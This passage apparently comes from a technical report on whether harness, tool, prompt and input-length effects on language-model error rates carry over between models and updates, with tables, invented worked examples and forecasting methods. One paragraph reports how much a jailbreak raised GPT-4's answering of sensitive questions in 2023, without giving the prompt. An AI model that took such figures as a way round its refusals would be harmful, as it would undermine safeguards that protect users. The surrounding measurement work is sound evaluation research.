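The models gained nearly equal amounts from the tool, which is better evidence that its effect carries over between models than that it depends on the model. The paper instead presents the result as an interaction between model and harness, because the tool was enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If every model gains about the same amount, giving the tool to both can reverse their order only when they are almost tied, whereas giving it to only one can reverse a gap of two points.

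*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares small and large tool sets on 642 programming tasks. One harness, mini-swe-agent, offers only the bash command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Two others, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no time limit. Accuracy hardly differed between harnesses for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Of the six comparisons between harnesses, three for each model, the only significant difference was 1.7 points for Kimi K3, between the two harnesses with larger tool sets.

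An agent with a command line can already read, search and edit files, so the additional tools make these jobs more convenient but add few new abilities. These results therefore don't show that tools are unimportant. Removing web search is different, because the agent may have no other source of current information.

The harness's effect on token use varied more between the two models. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent but 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses. If an operator sets a fixed budget per task and it runs out before the agent finishes, the choice of harness might therefore affect Kimi's error rate in a way the benchmark doesn't show.

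Across all three models, the task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. As with the prompt wordings Messing studied, a small average effect doesn't rule out larger, opposite effects on individual models.

### The same model in different harnesses

Comparisons of whole harnesses, which many papers call scaffolds, have produced much larger differences. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests agents on analyzing biological data. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was 38.4% in a slightly modified minimal harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness called Latch. The two fuller harnesses seemed to help mainly on tasks with many steps and intermediate programming.

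The gap was even larger on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. It scored 42.2% in a harness called CORE-Agent and 33.3% in a general-purpose one, according to the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Claude Code's advantage was especially large after the researchers corrected a few grading errors by hand, according to Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard.

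For *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), researchers tested three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, on 15 retail tasks. One harness uses the model's built-in format for tool calls. Another, ReAct, has the model write out a thought and then an action as ordinary text. The table compares the weakest and strongest harness in each of these experiments:

| Model | Benchmark | Weakest harness | Strongest harness | Errors in weakest ÷ errors in strongest |
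|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SpatialBench | Minimal, 38.4% | Latch, 61.7% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench Hard | General-purpose, 33.3% | Claude Code, 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | τ-bench retail | ReAct, 8 of 15 | Built-in calls, 11 of 15 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | τ-bench retail | ReAct, 7 of 15 | Built-in calls, 10 of 15 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | τ-bench retail | ReAct, 6 of 15 | Built-in calls, 10 of 15 | 1.8 |

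ReAct was the worst harness for all three models on τ-bench, and its multipliers were similar across models. But with 15 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's multiplier runs from about 0.6 to 4.7. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size because the direction was the same for models from two vendors.

A fourth harness, which adds solved examples, tied for best on Sonnet, with 11 tasks solved, but was second-worst on Haiku, with 8. Sonnet solved one more task than Haiku with each of the other three harnesses, and three more with this one. The two-task difference could be luck, but the pattern fits the mixed effects of few-shot examples on ordinary questions.

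*SciWorkBench* (2026) reports less agreement between models. It tests four models on scientific work in two agent harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither harness was consistently better across models, and the effect of the harness also depended on the scientific field. Switching from Codex to Claude Code may therefore reduce one model's errors but not another's.

Other experiments had similar results. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace of five models in three harnesses on GAIA, in which a single model's score differed by up to 28 points between harnesses. It also cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that the risk of such reversals depends on the benchmark. Changing the harness can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score, so runs with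 the same average score may fail on different tasks.

The case for stability is strongest for good general-purpose programming harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that a model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points across harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically clear. Each harness tended to produce the same kind of failure whichever model it ran. OpenCode's failures often involved idle loops that used up the time limit, while OpenHands-SDK agents tended to fail at checking their work or to run out of turns. A team could therefore reuse its list of likely failures after changing the model, even if it had to measure again how often they occur.

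Harness effects may also have shrunk as models improved. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published scores on a software benchmark ranged from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The ratio of the weakest harness's error rate to the strongest's fell from 1.4 to 1.2.

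This comparison probably exaggerates the decline. The scores for the newer models cover only three harnesses and leave out the two that were weakest and strongest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also mix two versions of Opus, since the 73.2% is from Opus 4 and a score of 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent is from Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench Hard show that a recent model's score can still depend heavily on the harness.

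### Models trained with their own tools

Harness effects are harder to generalize from one model to another than the effect of input length, because developers train models to use particular tools. Suppose one developer trains its model to edit a file by replacing a piece of text, and another trains its model to write a patch that lists the changed lines. If both models run in a harness that accepts only patches, only the second uses the editing method it was trained on, so the same harness is a different experimental condition for each model.

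Published scores are consistent with an advantage for the developer's own harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a gain of 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, when Grok 4 moved from SWE-agent to the harness of its developer, xAI. It also finds that vendors' reported scores consistently exceed the best results with open-source harnesses, by 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. It attributes this advantage to better prompts, selection among several attempts and more computation, all of which could help even a model that had never seen the harness.

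A model does not always do best in its developer's harness. On *SpatialBench*, Opus 4.5 scored 13.6 points higher in Latch than in Claude Code. Familiarity with a harness is thus only one of several influences, and a harness designed for the task can outweigh it.

The same difficulty affects the Princeton results. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results. Renaming `reservation_id` to `reservationId` might confuse a model trained mostly on the first style but make the tool more familiar to a model trained mostly on the second. An average over 15 models doesn't show which effect occurred, and the cap at 1 would prevent any gain for the second model from being recorded.

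Familiarity can also change between versions of the same model. If a developer trains the new version on a new set of tools, a customer's unchanged harness may suit it less well. The measured effect of removing the search tool, for example, would then include the new version's difficulty with the remaining tools. The developer may also have trained the new version on a popular third-party harness that was unfamiliar to the old one, which would make that harness look better after the update.

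An analyst can separate the model's effect from the harness's by running the old model and its successor on the same tasks in both the developer's harness and the customer's. Suppose the old model has an error rate of 20% in the developer's harness and 30% in the customer's, a multiplier of 1.5, and the successor has rates of 10% and 24%, a multiplier of 2.4. Upgrading would halve errors in the developer's harness but cut them by only a fifth in the customer's. Developers' announcements usually report results from their own harnesses, so a customer who keeps an existing harness should measure tool effects in that harness.

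## Observations of models that change while in use

Comparing an old model and its successor side by side requires access to both and knowledge of when one replaced the other. Customers of hosted models may have neither, because they send requests to a model name and the company running the service controls what runs under that name. Much of the evidence about changes therefore comes from people who repeated a test under the same name and got different results.

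### Two GPT-4 snapshots in 2023

In the best-known case, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered openly. On one task in the paper's first version, saying whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described the drop as a complete reversal.

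However, all 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test, on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no small factors. The March version almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite, so the June version did better on the second test. The post concludes that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost ability.

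Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their composites were easier, since more than half of the composite numbers in their range are even. GPT-4 could thus seem to get much worse, somewhat worse or better, depending on the mix of numbers.

Answer formatting affected the coding results similarly. The share of GPT-4's unedited programs that passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers tested only the code, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

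These are changes in total error rates, but Chen and colleagues also varied some conditions on both snapshots. Their accuracy figures give these error rates without and with each condition:

| Condition and task | Model | March: error rates | Multiplier | June: error rates | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, primes | GPT-4 | 40.4% → 16.0% | 0.40 | 49.0% → 48.9% | 1.00 |
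| Step-by-step prompt, primes | GPT-3.5 | 49.5% → 50.4% | 1.02 | 39.6% → 23.8% | 0.60 |
| Step-by-step prompt, counting puzzle | GPT-4 | 73.0% → 16.4% | 0.22 | 68.0% → 64.8% | 0.95 |
| Step-by-step prompt, counting puzzle | GPT-3.5 | 67.8% → 69.4% | 1.02 | 72.4% → 51.8% | 0.72 |
| Removing extra text, coding | GPT-4 | 48% → 48% | 1.00 | 90% → 30% | 0.33 |
| Removing extra text, coding | GPT-3.5 | 78% → 54% | 0.69 | 98% → 52% | 0.53 |

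Between March and June, the step-by-step prompt lost nearly all its benefit for GPT-4 and became useful for GPT-3.5. Anyone relying only on the March figures would have recommended it for the wrong model in June. GPT-4's June version mostly did not follow the instruction, and its average answer about primes shrank from 638 characters to 4. The prime results come from 1,000 questions and the puzzle results from 500, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The coding test had only 50 problems, too few to show that the effect on GPT-3.5 changed.

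Between March and June, the effect of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) on GPT-4 grew as a ratio but shrank as a difference. In March, the jailbreak raised the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered from 21% to 78%, a factor of 3.7 and a difference of 57 percentage points. In June, it raised the share from 5% to 31%, a factor of 6.2 and a difference of 26 points.

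### How updates reach users

Dated snapshots let a customer choose when to switch versions, but only until the developer retires the old one. In 2023 OpenAI kept snapshots for a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The figure for the first GPT-5 snapshot is sixteen months. Customers who use a moving label such as `chat-latest` can't choose when to switch.

A developer can also route requests for an old model to a newer one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In the summer of 2026, the researchers, who work at Google, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select the questions. Before the main evaluation, Google deprecated that model and routed its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left 3.5 Flash out. The paper has no results for 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't show whether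 error rates changed. An analyst who missed the change and repeated a test under the old name would have recorded the newer model's errors as the old model's.

ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. Changing the topic of a conversation can therefore change which model responds, and a test through the API won't reveal this.

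### Repeated measurements in 2025 and 2026

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes to hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, and recorded the probabilities of the first output token. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can detect a single step of extra training, but it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or show whether the model makes more mistakes.

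Models with public weights can also differ between hosting companies. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compared answers to a fixed set of prompts every few hours. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint for its Kimi K2 model showed no change, while DeepInfra's endpoint for it changed at nearly every check. In December, their monitoring flagged a change at a third company, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) extends monitoring that uses only output text to 131 endpoints.

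*LLM Spirals of Delusion* finds a much larger change in behaviour. When tested through the API in mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI can point the model name used in these tests to an updated version. A different team ran the August test, so the setup may explain part of the difference, but GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months.

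In October, the audit also compared the API with the ordinary chat interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as through chat, whereas GPT-5 showed slightly less. The interface effect went in opposite directions for the two models, although the audit included only a small number of chat conversations.

The closest thing to a repeated measurement of condition effects comes from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang put the same moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August under one model name. Anthropic's documentation promises not to update the weights or configuration behind such a name, but says that changes in the serving layer can cause "minor differences". With reasoning off, Huang measured two effects on a scale where 1 is the largest possible:

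| Condition | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which the answers appear | 0.176 | 0.091 |
| "Approve" or "oppose" in the question | 0.273 | 0.273 |

Both effects are shifts in moral judgement rather than error rates, and their cause is unknown. One effect halved and the other stayed the same. The halving comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found declines of 41% to 48%. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned in 59% of its June answers and none of its August answers. An analyst who measured the benefit of that setting in June therefore could not assume the same benefit in August, even under the same model name.

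Huang also measured how often models repeat their answers to identical prompts when nothing is known to have changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to 97.5% of prompts four weeks apart, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so for only 85.6% within two weeks. A change in one answer in ten would therefore be unusual for Haiku but normal for Luna.

A single failure is weak evidence that a model was updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The paper suggests a silent infrastructure change, but random variation could explain the failure equally well.

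### Serving faults and developers' advice

Developers' incident reports can establish causes that outsiders can only suspect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 without a new model version. The first sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens, affecting 0.8% of requests initially and 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third made the software drop the most probable next token.

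A serving problem like the routing fault could distort a length multiplier. For example, a model might normally get 2% of short questions and 6% of long ones wrong, a multiplier of 3, while the wrong servers raise the error rate on short questions to 10%. If 16% of short requests go to those servers, the baseline becomes 0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 10% = 3.3%, and the multiplier falls to 1.8. Anthropic's routing also tended to send later requests from the same user to the same server. If all of an analyst's short questions went to the wrong servers, the multiplier would be 0.6, and longer inputs would appear to reduce errors. Anthropic gives no error rates for the misrouted requests, so the real distortion is unknown.

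Anthropic's own evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. They also at first missed the harness changes in Claude Code in spring 2026. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The instruction that capped text between tool calls passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set of evaluations revealed its harm.

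Developers sometimes tell users to revise prompts or settings for a new model. For example, OpenAI advised users not to ask o1 to think step by step. After repairing the third serving fault, Anthropic told users that in rare cases they might benefit from adjusting top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely words. Anthropic has since begun to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model separately, and to limit changes meant for one model to that model. This is evidence that developers expect a prompt's effect to differ between models, but it doesn't show how large the difference will be on a particular customer's tasks.

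### Why a change in total errors is hard to interpret

Most users see only their total error rate before and after an update. In this invented example, the total rises from 3% to 4% for three different reasons:

| Situation | Errors, short input | Errors, long input | Share of long input | Total errors | Length multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.0% | 6.0% | 25% | 3% | 3 |
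| Users send more long documents | 2.0% | 6.0% | 50% | 4% | 3 |
| Errors rise by a third everywhere | 2.7% | 8.0% | 25% | 4% | 3 |
| Errors rise only on long documents | 2.0% | 10.0% | 25% | 4% | 5 |

Only the last case changes the length multiplier. The total can also stay the same while the multiplier changes, if the model makes fewer errors on short documents and more on long ones. Users may cause the shift in workload by giving harder tasks to a model they have heard is better.

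The harness, the program that runs the model, can also affect measured error rates. Chen and colleagues used a standard harness called LangChain to run GPT-4 as an agent that searched Wikipedia. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that LangChain could not read, so part of the improvement probably came from LangChain being able to read more of the answers.

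Changing the test setup can affect scores as much as changing the model. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) had models play a chess variant with a hidden piece and scored their estimates of where it was. Rebuilding the test setup improved the score of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 0.043 on the same day and under the same model name (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.067). With the rebuilt setup, switching to a Gemini 3.7 model improved the score by about 0.037. The two improvements aren't strictly comparable, because the models named different numbers of possible squares. But a researcher who changed both the setup and the model at once could easily have credited the new model with an improvement that came from the setup.

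### A fixed test set

A repeated test can separate these causes if it keeps the questions, prompts, settings, harness and scoring program the same. Each question should appear under the reference condition and every condition of interest, so that each round gives multipliers as well as a total. The questions should also be balanced across the possible correct answers. Otherwise, a change in guessing will look like a change in ability, as it did with the primes. Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that a developer will train on them.

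Running the whole set twice on the same day shows how much the results vary by chance. When Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey, 2.8% of answers differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, compared with 27% between March and June. Saving the full outputs lets the analyst rescore both old and new answers with a corrected scoring program if a new version starts adding formatting marks. If the harness has to change, running the old and new harnesses on the same model on the same day measures the effect of that change separately.

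Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, so an analyst could use it to detect changes and run the full test set when it finds one. But the method can also pick up changes in serving software that don't affect errors, and it works only where the provider returns token probabilities.

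Five hundred questions per condition would have been more than enough to detect the loss of the step-by-step effect on GPT-4, but detecting smaller changes takes far more. The analyst also has to run the first round before an update, because customers can no longer measure the old model once its requests are rerouted to a new one, as they were from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash.

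## Predicting a new model's condition effects and deciding when to measure again

When a developer announces a new model, analysts usually have data only for older models, so any estimate of the new model's condition effects is a forecast. Researchers can check how far off such forecasts tend to be by predicting one existing model's results from those of the other models and comparing the prediction with the real results.

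### Prompts moved from one model to another

Using a prompt on one model because it helped another is a simple case of transport, with the prompt as the condition. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used six programs to search for prompts that help language models solve chess puzzles. They then tried the best prompt from each of seven models on the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt with no real effect would raise accuracy about half the time, so success on one model was only modest evidence of success on another.

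The size of a prompt's gain on its own model also didn't predict whether it would help other models. Of all the prompts, the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite helped its own model most, but it hurt five of the seven other models. The prompt for Jev, a model that started with one of the lowest scores, helped all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Lesort and colleagues chose each model's prompt by its score on the same puzzles they used for the comparison, which exaggerates the gains on the original models.

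*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) compares a model's own prompts with prompts from another model on fresh questions. Across four models and four kinds of programming task, a model's own prompt raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, and another model's prompt raised it by 1.3. For predicting which error a program would produce, another model's prompt added 4.4 points, compared with 6.0 for the model's own. For predicting a program's input, the model's own prompt added 3.5 points, but another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 0.7.

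Other experiments had similar results. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did harm. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the solved examples in prompts and tested the shortened prompts on six models. Most still worked on other models, but one from a Qwen model failed on all five others. An analyst predicting a prompt's benefit on a new model should therefore expect it to be smaller and allow for the possibility that the prompt does harm.

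### Forecasts with whole models or combinations held out

Forecasts of total scores can be fairly accurate. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each run combines a model with a harness. Bulut set aside a fifth of the runs at a time and predicted their scores from the rest:

| What the other runs included | Runs predicted | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the true ability |
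|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same harness | 24 | 4.6 points | 58% |
| The model and the harness, but not together | 36 | 7.4 points | 94% |
| Only one of the two | 83 | 11.2 points | 96% |
| Neither | 23 | 11.7 points | 100% |

The two runs in the first row had the same labels, but their results differed by more than sampling error can explain, probably because the harness version or the number of attempts had changed. The intervals were therefore much too narrow.

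Bulut's forecasts were accurate mainly because models differ far more than harnesses do. The error in the second row was 7.4 points, but averaging the same model's scores in other harnesses gave an error of 7.2 points. Information about the harness added nothing there, so the result doesn't show that Bulut could predict a harness's effect. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, that information reduced the error only from 4.9 to 4.1 points.

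*Agent psychometrics* (2026) makes similar forecasts by assuming that a model and a harness each contribute a fixed amount to the agent's ability. Bulut's tests rejected this assumption, although the departures from it were small compared with the differences between models. The departures had a standard deviation of 0.54 on the log-odds scale on SWE-bench Verified and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

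Those departures matter more when estimating the effect of changing the harness, because comparing two harnesses on one model involves two departures. The standard deviation of the comparison is therefore √2 times as large, or 0.76 on the first benchmark and 0.44 on the second. Even if an analyst knew the average odds ratio between the two harnesses exactly, the 95% range for a particular model would extend a factor of 4.5 either side of it on the first benchmark and 2.4 on the second. Part of this spread is noise between runs, so the true effects vary somewhat less.

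*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) comes closer to predicting condition effects. The condition is the language of a maths question. For held-out languages, the researchers predicted average difficulty to within 3.2 points and a particular model's score to within 6.0. Language features explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models responded to each language. The average effect of a condition was therefore much easier to predict than its effect on one model.

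*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses a method similar to applying an old multiplier to a new baseline. The researchers fine-tuned several models and measured how often they gave unsafe answers inside and outside the domain of the fine-tuning. A formula fitted to four models predicted the fifth model's rate outside the domain from its rate inside. The median score was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the fifth model's average. In 7 of 50 tests the score was negative, meaning the formula did worse than guessing the average.

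Some effects are too specific to appear in an average. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (*Surrogate Fidelity*, 2026) deleted one sentence at a time from reading-comprehension questions and recorded how much each deletion changed a model's preference for "true" over "false". For a typical pair among 11 models, one model's preferences explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but its deletion effects explained only 45% of the variation in the other's deletion effects. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the 45% fell to 17%. When they repeated the sentence test on the same model, the effects in one run explained at least 91% of the variation in the other, so noise explains little of the disagreement between models.

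The highest agreement on sentence deletions, 83%, was between Llama 3.1 70B and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B. The two models also had almost the same length multiplier in Roig's document tests. Transporting condition effects to a successor that stays close to its predecessor may therefore be much safer than these averages suggest, but an outsider often can't tell how close the successor is.

None of these studies predicts a condition's multiplier for an entirely new model and then measures the error of that prediction. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits one formula to model size and one condition, the strength of the hints added to a question. But it uses the formula to forecast larger models' scores without hints, so it tests the baseline, not the effect. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts a range for an untested model instead of a single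 number, but it also predicts benchmark scores rather than condition effects.

### A range for an untested model

An analyst can calculate a similar range for a multiplier. Suppose tests on many older models give a typical multiplier of 3 for long documents. The calculation uses logarithms because multipliers are ratios, and on a log scale halving and doubling are equally large changes. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the logarithm between models is 0.7. The steps are:

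1. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10.
2. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, and 1.96 × 0.7 = 1.37.
3. The range for the logarithm is therefore 1.10 − 1.37 = −0.27 to 1.10 + 1.37 = 2.47.
4. Converting back gives e^−0.27 = 0.8 and e^2.47 = 12.

The new model's multiplier could therefore plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 12. There is about a 6% chance that it is below 1, meaning that long documents reduce errors. If the new model's baseline error rate is 1% and the operator's limit is 5%, the typical multiplier predicts an error rate of 3% on long documents, but there is about a 23% chance that the rate exceeds the limit.

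Testing more of the older models makes the average more precise but hardly narrows this range, because the models really do differ. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, make the same point about medical trials and propose an interval for the effect in a new one. In the notation of *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, it is:

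average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation between models, and SE is the standard error of the average. The value of t is close to 2 when there are many models and larger when there are few. With an average multiplier of 3 and τ = 0.7, and assuming precise measurements of each model, the formula gives:

| Models tested | 95% range for the average multiplier | 95% range for a new model |
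|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 to 9.1 | 0.1 to 87 |
| 8 | 1.7 to 5.4 | 0.5 to 18 |
| 30 | 2.3 to 3.9 | 0.7 to 13 |
| 100 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 0.7 to 12 |

If a paper reports "a multiplier of 3 (2.6 to 3.4)" from 100 models, that interval is for their average multiplier. Using it to predict the multiplier for another model would be a serious mistake.

In Roig's overall error rates, the nine model versions compared earlier had length multipliers from 1.2 to 4.8, with a typical value of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.42 on the log scale. For a tenth version, the formula gives a range of 0.8 to 6.2. The upper limit is probably too low, because the nine versions come from only four developers and are not independent. The lower limit may also be too low, since longer input raised overall errors in almost all of Roig's models.

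The same data suggest that a model's predecessor is not always the best guide to its multiplier. Across the five updates, a version's multiplier typically differed from its predecessor's by a factor of 1.7, while the nine multipliers typically differed from their average by a factor of 1.5. Five updates are too few to be sure, but an analyst who has figures for several models should use them all rather than only the predecessor's.

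The formula also assumes what Higgins and colleagues call *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect the new model's multiplier to be higher or lower than any other's. A successor that reasons by default breaks this assumption if the older models answered directly. Higgins and colleagues allow for known differences by assuming that effects are exchangeable only after adjusting for them. The analyst could, for example, use only older models that reason, but would then have fewer models and a wider range.

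With few models, even a correctly calculated range can mislead. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of such intervals in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. With few studies, many intervals covered nearly all the true effects while others covered far too few, even when average coverage was close to 95%. A range based on five models is therefore a rough guide, and an analyst shouldn't treat its upper end as a safety limit.

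### A bridging test

A small experiment on the new model can narrow the range considerably. In a *bridging test*, the analyst runs the same test set on the old and new models in the same week, under both the baseline and the condition. If rerunning the old model doesn't reproduce its earlier figure, something in the test setup has changed, and the analyst should find out what before attributing any difference to the new model.

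The analyst sets the thresholds before seeing any results. Suppose that an error of up to a factor of two in the multiplier is tolerable. The analyst divides the new model's multiplier by the old one's, calculates a 95% interval for this ratio and applies three rules:

- *Keep* the old figure if the whole interval lies between 0.5 and 2.
- *Replace* it if the interval extends beyond those limits and excludes 1, since the effect has then clearly changed.
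- *Widen* it in all other cases, because the test can't rule out an important change.

In this invented example, each model answers 2,000 short and 2,000 long questions. The old model gets 40 short ones wrong (2%) and 120 long ones (6%), for a multiplier of 3. The successor gets 20 short ones wrong (1%) and 90 long ones (4.5%), for a multiplier of 4.5. The ratio of the multipliers is 1.5. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/40 + 1/120 + 1/20 + 1/90) = 0.31, which gives an interval of 0.8 to 2.7. The interval includes 1 but extends beyond 2, so the analyst widens the figure. The successor's own results give a range of 2.8 to 7.3 for its multiplier, which also contains the old value of 3.

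Other results on the long questions would have led to other decisions:

| Successor's errors on 2,000 long questions | Multiplier | Ratio to old multiplier | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Keep |
| 90 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.7 | Widen |
| 180 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 to 5.4 | Replace |

This test takes 8,000 answers for a single condition, so bridging tests make the most sense for the few most important conditions. Their results also serve as a check on the other conditions. For example, if the multiplier for long documents has tripled, the analyst has less reason to trust the old figures for missing tools or odd formats.

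Choosing tasks carefully can reduce the number needed to measure a baseline. In Bulut's data, 25 tasks chosen one at a time to match the agent's ability predicted its score on all 500 tasks with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 points for the raw score on 25 random tasks. But an error of 3.2 points is far too large for a model with a baseline error rate of 1%. The method also relies on knowing how difficult each task is, and long input may make some tasks harder than others.

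### Three policies for the next release

An operator with many conditions to track can carry the old multipliers over, measure everything again, or use the old multipliers as a weak starting estimate and update them with a small test. The last option is a Bayesian method, which combines earlier evidence with new data and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers such a method for language model scores and allows the reuse of earlier evidence "when justified".

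With ten conditions and the successor from the bridging example, all three policies start with 2,000 short questions to measure the new baseline. Measuring everything adds 2,000 questions per condition, and updating adds 200. If the model gets 9 of the 200 long questions wrong, the new test alone gives a multiplier of 4.5, and the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/20 + 1/9) = 0.40. The old estimate is 3, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives the new test 75% of the weight and a combined estimate of 4.1.

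| Policy | Answers needed for ten conditions | Estimated multiplier, long documents | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry over | 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.8 to 12 |
| Update | 4,000 | 4.1 | 2.1 to 8.1 |
| Measure everything | 22,000 | 4.5 | 2.8 to 7.3 |

Updating takes less than a fifth as much work as measuring everything, and the range it gives is only moderately wider. This is partly because all ten conditions share one baseline, so extra baseline questions improve the estimate of every multiplier.

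The main risk of carrying figures over is that analysts tend to write down the multiplier of 3 and forget the range. Carrying figures over is still reasonable when no value in the range would change the decision, for instance when even a multiplier of 12 leaves errors below the limit. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a whole safety assessment may become invalid if its assumptions about the system fail, and assessors using their framework write those assumptions down. The record for a multiplier should include at least the model version, settings and harness used to measure it.

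The weakness of updating is that it pulls the estimate towards the old figure. Suppose long documents have no effect on the successor, and it gets 2 of 200 long questions wrong, the same rate as on short ones. The combined estimate would still be 1.8. An analyst who knows that the successor works differently should start from a wider range or ignore the old figure. Measuring everything avoids this bias but takes the most time, and the developer may release another model before the analyst has finished.

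### Updating human error probabilities with simulator data

Human reliability analysis has a precedent for updating predictions. In *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, Groth, Smith and colleagues started with SPAR-H's predictions and updated them with results from four crews at an American training simulator. The results came from a 2010 experiment by the Halden team, separate from the one with 14 crews.

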